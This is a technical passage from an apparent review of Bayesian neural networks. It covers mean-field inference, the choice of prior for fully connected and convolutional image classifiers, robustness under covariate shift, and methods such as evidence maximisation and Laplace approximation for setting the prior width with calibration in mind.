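The problem grows with the number of weights. Let all $P$ inputs have the same value in every training example, with a prior variance of 1 and $\sum_i \|x_i\|^2/s^2 = 100$. For a test input of length 1 of the same kind, the exact variance of the prediction is $1/(1+100)$ and the mean-field variance is $1/(1+100/P)$:

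| Number of weights | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.0099 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 0.011 |

With 1,024 weights, the mean-field prediction is almost as uncertain as the prior prediction. Cooling helps here because it multiplies the mean-field variance by $T$ without changing the mean.

The general result takes only a few steps. Write $S$ for the diagonal mean-field covariance. The trace of $AS$ is $P$, because each diagonal entry is $A_{jj}/A_{jj}$. Averaging the two predictive variances over the training inputs then gives

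$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^\top S x_i - x_i^\top \Sigma x_i\right) = \frac{s^2}{n\sigma^2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \operatorname{tr}S\right) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is never negative because mean-field inference underestimates the variance of the weights. The more it underestimates that variance, the more it overestimates the average variance of predictions on data like the training data.

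By this formula, the problem also gets worse as the prior widens. As the prior becomes flat, the average mean-field variance approaches $s^2P/n$, while the exact average approaches $s^2r/n$, where $r$ is the number of directions that the data determine. Mean-field inference with a wide prior therefore makes a model far too uncertain when it has many more weights than determined directions. In the example with 1,024 weights, raising the prior variance from 1 to 100 increases the mean-field variance from 0.91 to 9.3, while the exact variance stays at 0.01.

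Cooling does not repair the approximation everywhere. In the example with two weights, the exact variance for an input at right angles to the training data is 1, but the mean-field variance is 0.02, and cooling shrinks it further. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern on real regression data, using 500 fixed basis functions so that they could compute the exact posterior. Temperatures below 1 brought the predictions closest to the exact ones on ordinary test data, but unfamiliar inputs always required higher temperatures, often above 1. Tuning the temperature on ordinary test data may therefore make the model overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

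In a classifier, extra variance in the logits pulls the averaged probabilities towards one another, so the same mechanism would cause underconfidence. The evidence for neural networks is still limited. Odgers and colleagues used mean-field inference to train two networks on points from a sine curve, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network was much less certain where it had data.

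Mean-field inference does not always behave this way. Izmailov and colleagues ran it at $T=1$, starting from the weights of an ordinary trained network, and it was particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100.

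## How do the effects differ between small fully connected and small convolutional networks?

On small grey-scale images, the prior has more influence on a fully connected Bayesian network than on a convolutional one. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few very large weights, lowered the error and the NLL of their small fully connected network. In their small convolutional network, all the priors gave similar results at $T=1$. Calibration varied more with the data set than with the architecture. The difference in error and NLL likely arises because the images leave many first-layer weights of a fully connected network almost undetermined, while every part of every image helps determine each filter weight in a convolutional network.

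### Where the weights are

The three layers of weights differ greatly in size between the two networks. The table leaves out biases. Its last two columns give the standard deviation of the prior under He's initialisation rule:

| Layer | Weights, fully connected | Weights, convolutional | Prior s.d., fully connected | Prior s.d., convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78,400 | 576 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
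| Second | 10,000 | 36,864 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Output | 1,000 | 16,000 or 31,360 | 0.14 | 0.04 or 0.03 |
| Total | 89,400 | 53,440 or 68,800 | | |

Fortuin and colleagues do not specify whether their convolutional network adds a border of zeros before each convolution, which affects the size of its output layer. The first layer holds about 1 per cent of the convolutional network's weights with or without the border, compared with about 88 per cent of the fully connected network's.

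The rule also gives the first layers of the two networks very different priors. With 60,000 training images, the prior corresponds to a weight decay of 0.0065 for the first fully connected layer and 0.000075 for the first set of filters.

The experiments compared the Gaussian prior with two heavy-tailed ones, the Laplace prior and a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom. At equal variance, the probability that a weight lies more than four standard deviations from zero is 0.00006 under the Gaussian, 0.0035 under the Laplace and 0.006 under the Student-t. Among 89,400 weights, that is about 6 under the Gaussian, 310 under the Laplace and 550 under the Student-t.

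The candidates for the convolutional network also included a Gaussian prior that correlates the nine weights of a filter. Two weights $d$ pixels apart have correlation $e^{-d}$, which is 0.37 for direct neighbours and 0.06 for opposite corners. Filters from this prior are smoother than filters with independent weights.

### Sampling the posterior

Fortuin and colleagues sampled with stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo in 60 cycles of 45 passes through the data. In each cycle the learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls to zero, and the sampler adds noise only during the last 15 passes. They saved the network after each of the last five passes, for a total of 300 samples. They discarded the first 50 because these may still depend on the starting point. They ran five chains for every combination of prior, data set, temperature and architecture.

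Two thirds of each cycle is therefore ordinary training, so the samples may favour regions that an optimiser reaches easily. The R-hat diagnostic compares variation between and within chains, and values up to about 1.01 indicate good mixing. For the loss, the worst value was 1.007 in the fully connected network and 1.009 in the convolutional one, against 1.125 in a 20-layer ResNet. Poor mixing is therefore unlikely to explain differences between the two small networks, although R-hat cannot detect an error that all the chains share.

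### Weights trained under a flat prior

Fortuin and colleagues looked for candidate priors by training both networks on MNIST without weight decay and examining the weights. In both networks, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution matched the tails reasonably well. The researchers suggest that each unit responds to a small region of the image, so it has a few large weights there and many near zero elsewhere.

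Neighbouring weights in the convolutional filters were also strongly correlated, while distant weights were negatively correlated in the first layer and uncorrelated in the second. In the fully connected network, only the first layer showed a similar pattern, among weights for neighbouring pixels.

These histograms are weak evidence about the right prior for any one weight. In MNIST, 67 of the 784 pixels are black in every training image. If black enters the network as zero, the 6,700 first-layer weights on those pixels never receive a gradient, and without weight decay they keep their initial values. A histogram of the whole layer then mixes these unchanged weights with trained ones, and a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. The largest weights also depend on when training stops.

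It is also unclear whether a prior should reproduce the heavy tails of trained weights or counteract them, a question Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) raise in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their own prior is closer to reproducing them. It gives each unit a variance budget to divide among its incoming weights, often very unevenly, so that most weights shrink and a few stay large. In the experiments of Fortuin and colleagues, the answer differed between the fully connected and convolutional networks, even though both had heavy-tailed weights after ordinary training.

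### Error, likelihood and calibration

The table shows how the two heavy-tailed priors did relative to the Gaussian prior on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The last row concerns how well the network's uncertainty separates familiar images from images of another kind:

| Measure | Fully connected, MNIST | Fully connected, FashionMNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | Convolutional, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
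| Error and NLL | better | better | mostly worse | mostly worse |
| Calibration | worse | better | worse | not worse |
| Detecting unfamiliar images | similar | worse | mostly worse | mostly worse |

In the fully connected network, the heavy-tailed priors had lower error and NLL than the Gaussian prior, considerably so at $T=1$. The only exception was the Student-t prior on MNIST at low temperatures. Cooling helped the Gaussian prior but not the heavy-tailed ones. Fortuin and colleagues infer that the Gaussian prior stops the posterior from giving enough probability to weights that fit the data well, such as those that ordinary training finds. These results are direct evidence that the prior can cause the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks.

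In the convolutional network, all the priors performed similarly at $T=1$. Cooling below $T=1$ improved the results of the Gaussian priors and worsened those of the heavy-tailed ones. The correlated prior beat the independent Gaussian, but only slightly on these two data sets. Changing the shape of the prior therefore helps little when sampling the ordinary posterior of such a network, at $T=1$.

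Calibration did not follow the same pattern as error and NLL. Heavy-tailed priors gave worse calibration on MNIST in both networks, while on FashionMNIST they gave better calibration in one network and no worse in the other. Cooling also improved calibration on FashionMNIST and harmed it on MNIST, in both architectures. A possible explanation is that both changes increase confidence, since cooling usually makes a Bayesian average more confident and heavy-tailed priors may do the same. This would help if the networks were underconfident on FashionMNIST and do harm if they were overconfident on the rotated digits used to test MNIST calibration. This remains a guess, because calibration error does not show whether confidence was too high or too low.

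In both architectures, using a Bayesian average instead of a single network mattered more than which of these priors the average used. Almost all the Bayesian averages had better NLL, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images than a single network trained with stochastic gradient descent. The single network's results on these measures fell outside the range of the plots that compare the priors, but its test error was often competitive.

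### Always-black pixels

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain how a prior can persist in a fully connected network however many images it trains on. A first-layer weight $w$ on an always-black pixel is in the same position as the third weight in the earlier three-input example, which kept its prior distribution because its input was zero throughout training. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

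$$p(w, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) = p(w)\; p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D)$$

A MAP estimate sets $w$ to zero, while a posterior sample gives it a random value, so the two networks can agree on clean digits but disagree when the pixel is nonzero.

The same happens when a weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in every training image. One combination of each first-layer unit's weights and bias then keeps its prior distribution, so changes to a test image that alter this sum affect the hidden units through weights drawn at random from the prior.

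Their fully connected network had two hidden layers of 256 units and a prior variance of 1/100. Roughly calculated, input noise with a standard deviation of 3 on the 67 always-black pixels alone adds a random term with a standard deviation of about 2.5 to the sum in each unit of the first hidden layer. A prior with ten times the standard deviation would make this term ten times larger without changing the fit to the training images.

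The study sampled this network with HMC, keeping 90 samples from one chain, and compared it with a MAP estimate and with mean-field variational inference. These are the accuracies on clean and altered MNIST digits:

| Test images | MAP estimate | Mean-field inference | HMC average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
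| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe added | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |

The three methods differ by less than one percentage point on clean digits, so a test on ordinary images would not have revealed the weakness. Mean-field inference lost less accuracy than HMC under noise because its approximation is cruder. It gives each weight a separate Gaussian, so it cannot leave a combination of weights at its prior while fitting the rest to the data, unless that combination is a single weight on an always-black pixel.

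Small training sets leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training images, the MAP estimate classified 66.4 per cent of test digits correctly and the HMC average 53.4 per cent. With 100 images, the figures were 74.3 and 65.4 per cent, and with 1,000 they were nearly equal at 90.2 and 90.3 per cent. This comparison covered only the fully connected network.

Under a flat prior, weights that the training data don't affect have an improper posterior. In a single network trained without weight decay, they keep their initial values, so robustness depends on those values. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks without weight decay were competitive on altered digits because their initial weights were small. When they started fully connected networks from larger random weights, accuracy fell on most kinds of altered digits.

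### Shared filters

A convolutional filter applies the same nine weights at the border of an image and in the middle, where the strokes are, so the always-black pixels in MNIST leave none of its weights undetermined. A first-layer filter in the network of Fortuin and colleagues passes over roughly 40 million patches, while a fully connected unit has 60,000 images to determine 784 weights.

In a convolutional network, patterns that are rare within a patch can still leave some combinations of filter weights close to their prior. Digits consist of smooth strokes, for example, so a fine checkerboard pattern hardly ever occurs in a training patch, and the data barely constrain the combination of weights that responds to it. Izmailov and colleagues prove a version of their result for patches, and found that these combinations followed the prior in HMC samples, while the MAP estimate set them close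 to zero. A convolutional Bayesian network copes well when a digit is moved sideways, because its patches stay almost unchanged. Random noise creates all kinds of patches, including the rare patterns that activate the weight combinations left close to the prior.

The study's convolutional network had two layers of 5×5 filters followed by three fully connected layers, and the same prior variance of 1/100. Weight sharing did not make the Bayesian average more robust to noise. Under Gaussian noise, the convolutional network's HMC average classified 32.7 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 43.2 per cent for the fully connected network. On photographs of house numbers, all the methods did about equally well with the fully connected network, but with the convolutional network the Bayesian averages scored nearly 20 points below the MAP estimate.

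Brightness causes a different problem. If every pixel of an image $x$ rises by $c$, the output of a filter with weights $w$ becomes, away from the edges,

$$\text{conv}(w, x + c) = \text{conv}(w, x) + c\sum_{a,b} w_{a,b}$$

Every output of that filter shifts by the same amount. With 25 weights of variance 1/100, the sum of the weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.5. A large negative shift can push all the outputs below zero, where ReLU sets them to zero and the filter stops contributing. With a Laplace prior, the convolutional network's Bayesian model average did no better than random guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten MAP estimates stayed above 90 per cent accuracy.

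Different priors therefore suit the two architectures. The EmpCov prior proposed in the study gives first-layer weights little variance along directions in which the training data hardly vary. It improved the fully connected network's accuracy across the altered MNIST digits. In the convolutional network it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7 to 58.3 per cent, but did little for brightness or fog. A second prior, which also pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero, fixed much of the brightness and fog problem but did not help with Gaussian noise.

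Fortuin and colleagues recommend a correlated prior for filters. Its positive correlations make a filter's nine weights tend to share a sign, which makes the variance of their sum 2.8 times what it would be with independent weights. The correlated prior should therefore make a network more sensitive to brightness, even though it does slightly better on ordinary test images. Neither study tested this prediction directly.

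Calibration on altered images is harder to judge, because Izmailov and colleagues focus on accuracy for MNIST. They report ECE for a small convolutional network on corrupted CIFAR-10 test images. On average, the HMC networks had better ECE and log-likelihood than the MAP estimate, but under strong corruption they were much worse than an ensemble of MAP estimates. For two of the strongest corruptions, they were worse than a single MAP estimate on both measures. Fortuin and colleagues' rotated digits are a milder test, because Bayesian networks were most competitive on rotated, shifted, sheared and rescaled images, so good calibration on those digits does not imply good calibration under noise.

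Averaging can also help a convolutional network more than a fully connected one. In another MNIST experiment, ten pixels revealed the digit's class in the training images but not in the test images. In the convolutional network, replacing the MAP estimate with the HMC average raised accuracy from 48.6 to 64.3 per cent and lowered the NLL from 2.21 to 1.33. In the fully connected network, it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 90.8 per cent but increased the NLL from 0.53 to 0.60.

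### Oversized networks and prior-like weights

Even without constant pixels, a network can have more weights than the data determine. In a network with one hidden layer, several units can together compute the same function as one by splitting its weights between them. Kobialka and colleagues show that, near the smallest weights that fit the data, a Gaussian prior spreads a unit's squared norm randomly but evenly on average over its $k$ copies. As $k$ grows, the typical size of each copy's weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the dependence between them fades. They call the resulting resemblance between posterior and prior "prior conformity".

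How strongly it affects each layer depends on the layer's size. Let $d_l$ be the number of weights in layer $l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ their prior variance. For ReLU networks without biases, the relation between layers described earlier has a general form:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_l\|^2}{\sigma_l^2} - d_l = B \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

Under the prior alone, $B$ would be zero. Scaling up any one layer has the same effect on the logits as scaling up any other, so the average slope of the loss under such a scaling is the same for all layers. Integration by parts over the posterior shows that $B$ is the negative of this slope, so a positive $B$ means that larger logits would, on average, improve the training fit of the posterior samples.

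Kobialka and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks. The argument uses only the scaling property, which convolution and max-pooling share, so it should also hold for the small convolutional network. Since $B$ is the same everywhere, the data change the total size of a small layer proportionally more than that of a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that $B$ were 500:

| Layer | Change in squared norm, fully connected | Change in squared norm, convolutional |
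|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6% | 87% |
| Second | 5% | 1.4% |
| Output | 50% | 1.6% or 3.1% |

The first layer of the fully connected network would keep almost exactly the squared norm expected under the prior, while the convolutional network would depart most from the prior in its first-layer filters. The identity concerns only a layer's total norm, so a layer with a prior-like norm can still contain learned structure.

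Experiments broadly agree with this. Kobialka and colleagues drew a million posterior samples for a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST, using 1,000 chains and a standard Gaussian prior. The weights of the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, while those of the input and output layers were often more concentrated or had several peaks. Fully connected networks on tabular data showed the same pattern. Kobialka and colleagues attribute the difference between layers to biases, which break the scaling property at the two ends of a network. Layer size may also contribute, since in one of these networks the input layer had 80 weights and each middle layer had 256.

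A network whose weights resemble the prior can still have learned from its data. The sampled weights kept intricate correlations, and averaging the predictions of the sampled convolutional networks classified 87.15 per cent of clothing images correctly, about the same as an ensemble of 1,000 separately trained networks (87.06 per cent). A flat prior on the biases alone was also fairly harmless. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, it gave the biases wider distributions than a Gaussian prior did, but with a similar shape around the peak.

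### Scaling the prior layer by layer

Jawla and Kelleher (2025), in *Layer wise Scaled Gaussian Priors for Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, isolated the effect of matching the prior variance to the size of each layer. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 12 units on eight tabular classification tasks, such as detecting forged banknotes. They sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that chooses the length of each simulated path automatically, and kept 400 networks from eight chains.

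The scaled Gaussian prior made sampling faster on all eight tasks without a clear loss of accuracy. On three of them, sampling took three to four times as long with a variance of 1 on every weight as with the scaled prior, and up to 20 times as long with a Cauchy prior, which has extremely heavy tails. The largest gain in accuracy among these three was on a data set of adult incomes, where the average accuracy over the classes was 0.76 with scaling and 0.74 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Macro F1, another score for the same task, was lower with scaling, at 0.51 against 0.56.

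A further test on two of the data sets used unscaled Gaussian priors with variances from 0.01 to 5. Wider priors took longer to sample. The narrowest made the sampled networks too similar and clearly reduced accuracy. Scaling by layer avoids a search for a single value that suits all the layers.

The Laplace and Cauchy priors caused numerical errors in Jawla and Kelleher's study, whereas heavy-tailed priors worked well in the fully connected networks of Fortuin and colleagues. Scale may explain the difference, because Jawla and Kelleher gave their heavy-tailed priors a scale of 1 for every weight, which made them wide as well as heavy-tailed. The study did not measure calibration error and included no convolutional networks, so it supports layer-wise scaling as a way to make sampling efficient, but not as a way to improve calibration.

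### Firm and tentative differences

The result on undetermined weights is the firmest because it is a theorem that does not depend on the digits, and HMC samples confirmed it on MNIST for both architectures. It is less certain which architecture suffers more, because the convolutional network did worse than the fully connected one under Gaussian noise but better when the digits were moved.

The evidence that heavy-tailed priors do better in fully connected networks comes from MNIST and FashionMNIST, which have the same image size and number of classes. On both data sets, Fortuin and colleagues found the same ordering of the priors with two to four layers and with variances four times larger or smaller. On MNIST, the ordering also held with two other activation functions. The advantage did not appear on nine regression tasks with tabular data, where the Student-t prior had the lowest median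 error on four, the Gaussian on three and the Laplace on two. R-hat was between 1.5 and 2.5 in these runs, so the chains had not converged and the regression results are weak evidence either way.

The finding that the prior's shape has a small effect in convolutional networks at $T=1$ has some independent support, since Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin later compared four prior families and also found overlapping curves. The effect on calibration is the least certain, because it changed sign between two similar data sets.

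None of these image experiments tested a wide or flat prior in a Bayesian average. Ignoring biases, the logits implied by the prior for a typical digit had a standard deviation of about 0.06 in the narrowest fully connected setting and 4 in the widest, compared with the 500 calculated earlier for a standard Gaussian on every weight. The stable ordering of the priors was therefore observed only among fairly narrow ones.

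## How should the width of the prior be chosen if calibration matters?

For a small classifier with tens of thousands of training examples, the simplest sound method is to try a range of prior variances and keep the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on validation data. Evidence maximisation and hierarchical priors need no validation data and can give each layer its own variance, but few experiments show how they affect calibration. Temperature scaling takes the least work and often corrects a single network's confidence on data similar to the training data, but it cannot lower confidence specifically on inputs far from the training data, as a distribution over the weights can.

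### Validation data and the choice of metric

The procedure is to hold out some images, train one network per prior variance and compare their scores on the held-out images. The scores can disagree. Suppose weak, medium and strong weight decay produce the three digit classifiers below. For simplicity, each has the same confidence on every image and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other nine digits:

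| Decay | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | NLL | NLL after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.5% | 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.138 | 0.111 |
| Medium | 98.4% | 0.990 | 0.006 | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Strong | 98.1% | 0.981 | 0 | 0.136 | 0.136 |

Accuracy is best with weak decay, ECE with strong decay and NLL with the medium setting. With 10,000 validation images, the 0.1-point gap in accuracy between the first two rows is smaller than the standard error of either figure. ECE can improve when a network becomes less accurate, as long as its confidence falls too. NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it is the best single criterion for a network whose probabilities will be used as they are. If temperature scaling will follow, the relevant figures are in the last column, where weak decay is best.

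The search for a prior variance also has to score the type of prediction that will be used. A variance that suits the MAP estimate may not suit the Bayesian average, because widening the prior makes a single network more confident but may hardly change the average.

Validation works only for a few settings at a time. Lampinen and Vehtari (2001) note in *Bayesian Approach for Neural Networks* that choosing from a very large set of models by cross-validation does not guarantee generalisation, because some model will fit the held-out data by luck. Comparing five values of one variance is safe, but trying five values for each of ten layers means comparing nearly ten million combinations.

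### Maximising the evidence

MacKay's evidence framework chooses the variance from the training data alone. It maximises the probability that the model gives to the training labels after averaging over the prior, called the evidence or marginal likelihood:

$$p(D \mid \sigma^2) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w \mid \sigma^2)\,dw = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{<i}, \sigma^2)$$

Here $D_{<i}$ is the set of examples before the $i$-th. Each factor on the right is the probability that the Bayesian average assigns to an example it has not yet seen, so the log evidence is a running total of log scores. It rewards calibrated probabilities from the Bayesian average, not from the MAP estimate.

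The Laplace approximation makes the integral tractable. Let $w_*$ be the MAP estimate and $h_1, \dots, h_d$ the curvatures of the summed training loss at $w_*$, without the prior, along its $d$ principal directions. Then

$$\log p(D \mid \sigma^2) \approx \log p(D \mid w_*) - \frac{\|w_*\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\left(1+\sigma^2 h_j\right)$$

A wider prior improves the fit and reduces the penalty on large weights. It also increases the last term, which adds a penalty for every direction in weight space that the data constrain much more tightly than the prior does.

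Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero, while holding $w_*$ and the curvatures fixed, gives MacKay's update:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\|w_*\|^2}{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\sigma^2 h_j}{1+\sigma^2 h_j}$$

The effective number of parameters, $\gamma$, increases by almost 1 for each direction that the data determine well and by almost 0 for each direction that they barely constrain. With curvatures of 1,000, 10 and 0.001 and a prior variance of 1, $\gamma$ is 1.91. If the squared norm of the weights is 5, the new prior variance is $5/1.91 \approx 2.6$. Dividing by 3, the total number of weights, would give 1.7, which is too small because the MAP estimate sets undetermined weights near zero whatever the prior's true width.

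MacKay's original procedure then retrained the network with the new variance and repeated both steps until the weights and the variance stopped changing. In a paper on classifiers, MacKay reported that the framework worked for choosing the strength of weight decay. He also pointed out that the evidence, unlike a validation score, has no sampling noise and has a gradient, so one can tune many variances at once.

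The evidence is less informative when the data are separable. In the one-weight example with two consistent training points, the exact evidence is 1/4 for a very narrow prior and rises towards 1/2 as the prior widens. Maximising it would therefore choose a flat prior, under which the MAP estimate's confidence approaches 1. MacKay's update instead settles at a variance of about 4 and a confidence of 0.82, because its Gaussian approximation fits this lopsided posterior poorly. In the example with training points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the exact evidence is 1/4 at every variance, because each label depends on a different weight and learning one doesn't change the prediction for the other.

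### Evidence maximisation in deep networks

Retraining from scratch for every update takes too long in large networks. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, adjust the variances during a single training run. For image classifiers, they pause every ten passes through the data, estimate the curvature and take 100 gradient steps on the log evidence to update a separate variance for each layer. With KFAC, a curvature estimate that keeps some correlations between the weights of a layer, training takes about twice as long as usual.

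They compared this method with cross-validation on small networks, using five random starts. The diagonal version ignores correlations between weights:

| Network and data | Cross-validation: accuracy, NLL | Evidence, KFAC: accuracy, NLL | Evidence, diagonal: accuracy, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.22%, 0.061 | 98.38%, 0.053 | 97.05%, 0.095 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.40%, 0.017 | 99.46%, 0.016 | 99.45%, 0.019 |
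| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 88.09%, 0.347 | 89.83%, 0.305 | 85.72%, 0.400 |
| Convolutional, FashionMNIST | 91.39%, 0.258 | 92.06%, 0.233 | 91.69%, 0.233 |

The KFAC version had the lower NLL in all four cases, but its accuracy was also higher, so the lower NLL does not by itself show better calibration. The crude diagonal estimate was adequate for the convolutional networks but clearly harmful for the fully connected ones.

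Immer and colleagues measured ECE for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Their method had a lower ECE than the baseline both with and without data augmentation, and its ECE without augmentation was lower than the baseline's with augmentation. They replaced batch normalisation, which conflicts with a Gaussian prior, and counted the data five times to account for augmentation. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one architecture, and the baseline used standard settings instead of a tuned prior.

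Tuning the prior width during training breaks the Laplace approximation's assumption that the weights are at a peak of the posterior. Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited*, explain why the method can still work. At each step, the usual formula gives a lower bound on the exact evidence of a linear approximation to the network around its current weights. If training converges, the bound becomes exact and the procedure ends where MacKay's retraining loop would end.

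They tested this on five small regression tasks with 50 hidden units. Online tuning was the best method or a close second, and on most tasks it beat training with fixed settings and early stopping on validation data. However, the estimated evidence peaked very early in training, well before the test error reached its minimum, so stopping at the peak would have been a mistake. The improvement came mostly from smaller prediction errors, so it is weak evidence about calibration.

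The method can also fail outright. On a small yacht data set, Immer and colleagues' version with the full curvature matrix had an NLL of 5.89, against 1.01 for a Laplace approximation with cross-validated settings. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes Lotfi and colleagues' broader criticism that the Laplace estimate covers only one of the posterior's many peaks, is sensitive to the prior variance and can rank models poorly. Optimising the variances first improves the ranking, and the primer describes the approach as reasonable on balance.

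### A prior on the variance

Evidence maximisation ends with one value of the variance. Neal's hierarchical models keep the variance uncertain and average over it along with the weights. Lampinen and Vehtari describe the usual form, in which the variance of a group of weights has an inverse-gamma prior:

$$p(\sigma^2) \propto (\sigma^2)^{-(\nu/2+1)}\exp\left(-\frac{\nu\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

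This prior carries as much information as having already observed $\nu$ weights with a mean square of $\sigma_0^2$. Lampinen and Vehtari typically set $\nu = 0.5$.

The sampler alternates between two steps. It updates the weights by HMC with the variance fixed, and then draws a new variance given the weights. Because the two densities have matching forms, the new variance again follows an inverse-gamma distribution, with $\nu + d$ in place of $\nu$ and

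$$\frac{\nu\sigma_0^2 + \|w\|^2}{\nu + d}$$

in place of $\sigma_0^2$. In a layer with 10,000 weights, the choice of $\nu$ and $\sigma_0^2$ hardly matters, since half a weight competes with 10,000. The same arithmetic slows the sampler down. Given the weights, the variance can stray from their mean square by only about 1.4 per cent, so the chain needs a great many alternations to move from a narrow prior to a wide one. Lampinen and Vehtari suspect that many published chains had not converged and that their results owed something to accidental early stopping.

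Giving a group of weights a shared, uncertain variance also differs from giving each weight a heavy-tailed prior. Fortuin notes in a review that averaging over the variance turns the Gaussian into a Student-t distribution, but this is a joint distribution over the whole group. The weights in the group therefore tend to be large or small together, whereas independent Student-t priors allow a few outliers among many small weights.

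Automatic relevance determination (ARD) goes further and gives the weights from each input their own variance, which shrinks if the data show that the input is irrelevant. The data contain no information about the weights from a pixel that is always black in training, so their variance keeps its prior distribution, and a vague prior allows large values. ARD could therefore make a Bayesian average less reliable on noisy digits than a single variance for the layer, which the other weights help to determine.

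Averaging over the variance does not correct other mistakes in the model. Lampinen and Vehtari fitted a network with ten hidden units to simulated data 100 times, assuming Gaussian noise. When the noise was Gaussian, the network's regression error was 0.2779, against 0.2784 for a committee of early-stopped networks. When the noise had heavier tails, the committee did better, at 0.2766 against 0.2828. Neither this experiment nor Lee's comparison of flat and hierarchical priors tested the calibration of a classifier.

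### Choosing the variance after training

One can train a network as usual, fit a Laplace approximation and only then choose its prior variance. The trained weights do not change, and the variance controls only how far the posterior spreads around them.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show what this does far from the data. If one multiplies an input by an ever larger number $\delta$, the logits of a ReLU network eventually grow in proportion to $\delta$, and its confidence approaches 1. Now put a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ on the last layer's weights only. For two classes and last-layer inputs $\phi$, a standard approximation to the averaged prediction replaces the logit $\mu^\top\phi$ with

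$$z = \frac{\mu^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

Far from the data, numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to $\delta$, so their ratio levels off. With $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ for the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction, the limiting confidence is at most

$$s\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right) = s\!\left(\|\mu\|\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}\left(h_{\max}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\right)}\right)$$

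The right-hand side holds for the Laplace approximation, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the training loss in the last layer. With $\|\mu\| = 2$ and $h_{\max} = 0.1$, for example:

| Prior variance | Upper limit on far-away confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | practically 1 |
| 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.74 |
| without limit | 0.73 |

A wider prior lowers confidence here because $\mu$ is already fixed, whereas it raises the confidence of a MAP estimate. If the same variance were also used in training, $\mu$ would grow with it. This approximation does not change the predicted class, since $z$ has the same sign as the original logit.

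A wide prior can also make the Laplace approximation far too uncertain about familiar data. In the one-weight example with a prior variance of 10,000, the loss is almost flat at the MAP estimate, so the Gaussian is very broad. The approximation's confidence at the training point $x=1$ is 0.59, compared with 0.996 for the exact Bayesian average.

Kristiadi and colleagues warn against choosing the largest variance. Validation likelihood alone is not enough to choose it either, because it covers only points near the training data. They instead choose the variance that minimises the NLL on validation images minus a multiple of the predictions' entropy, or spread, on images of random noise. In a test with the two MNIST digits that the network confused most often, average confidence on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100 fell from 100 to 67.5 per cent, but confidence on ordinary digits also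 fell, from 99.9 to 79.4 per cent. Accuracy should have stayed practically the same, so if it was near 99 per cent, the method made the network less confident on noise but left it with an ECE of about 0.2 on real digits.

In networks with normalisation layers, the Laplace variance also depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Kim and colleagues propose removing this dependence with a posterior over relative rather than absolute changes to each weight, so that rescaling a weight rescales its uncertainty too.

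In *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, Schnaus, Lee and colleagues (2023) replace the zero-centred prior when a related data set is available. They fit a Laplace approximation to the related data and use that posterior as the prior for the new task. They set the prior's width for each layer by minimising a bound on the test error rather than by grid search, and report a weaker cold posterior effect.

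### Priors on functions and penalties on miscalibration

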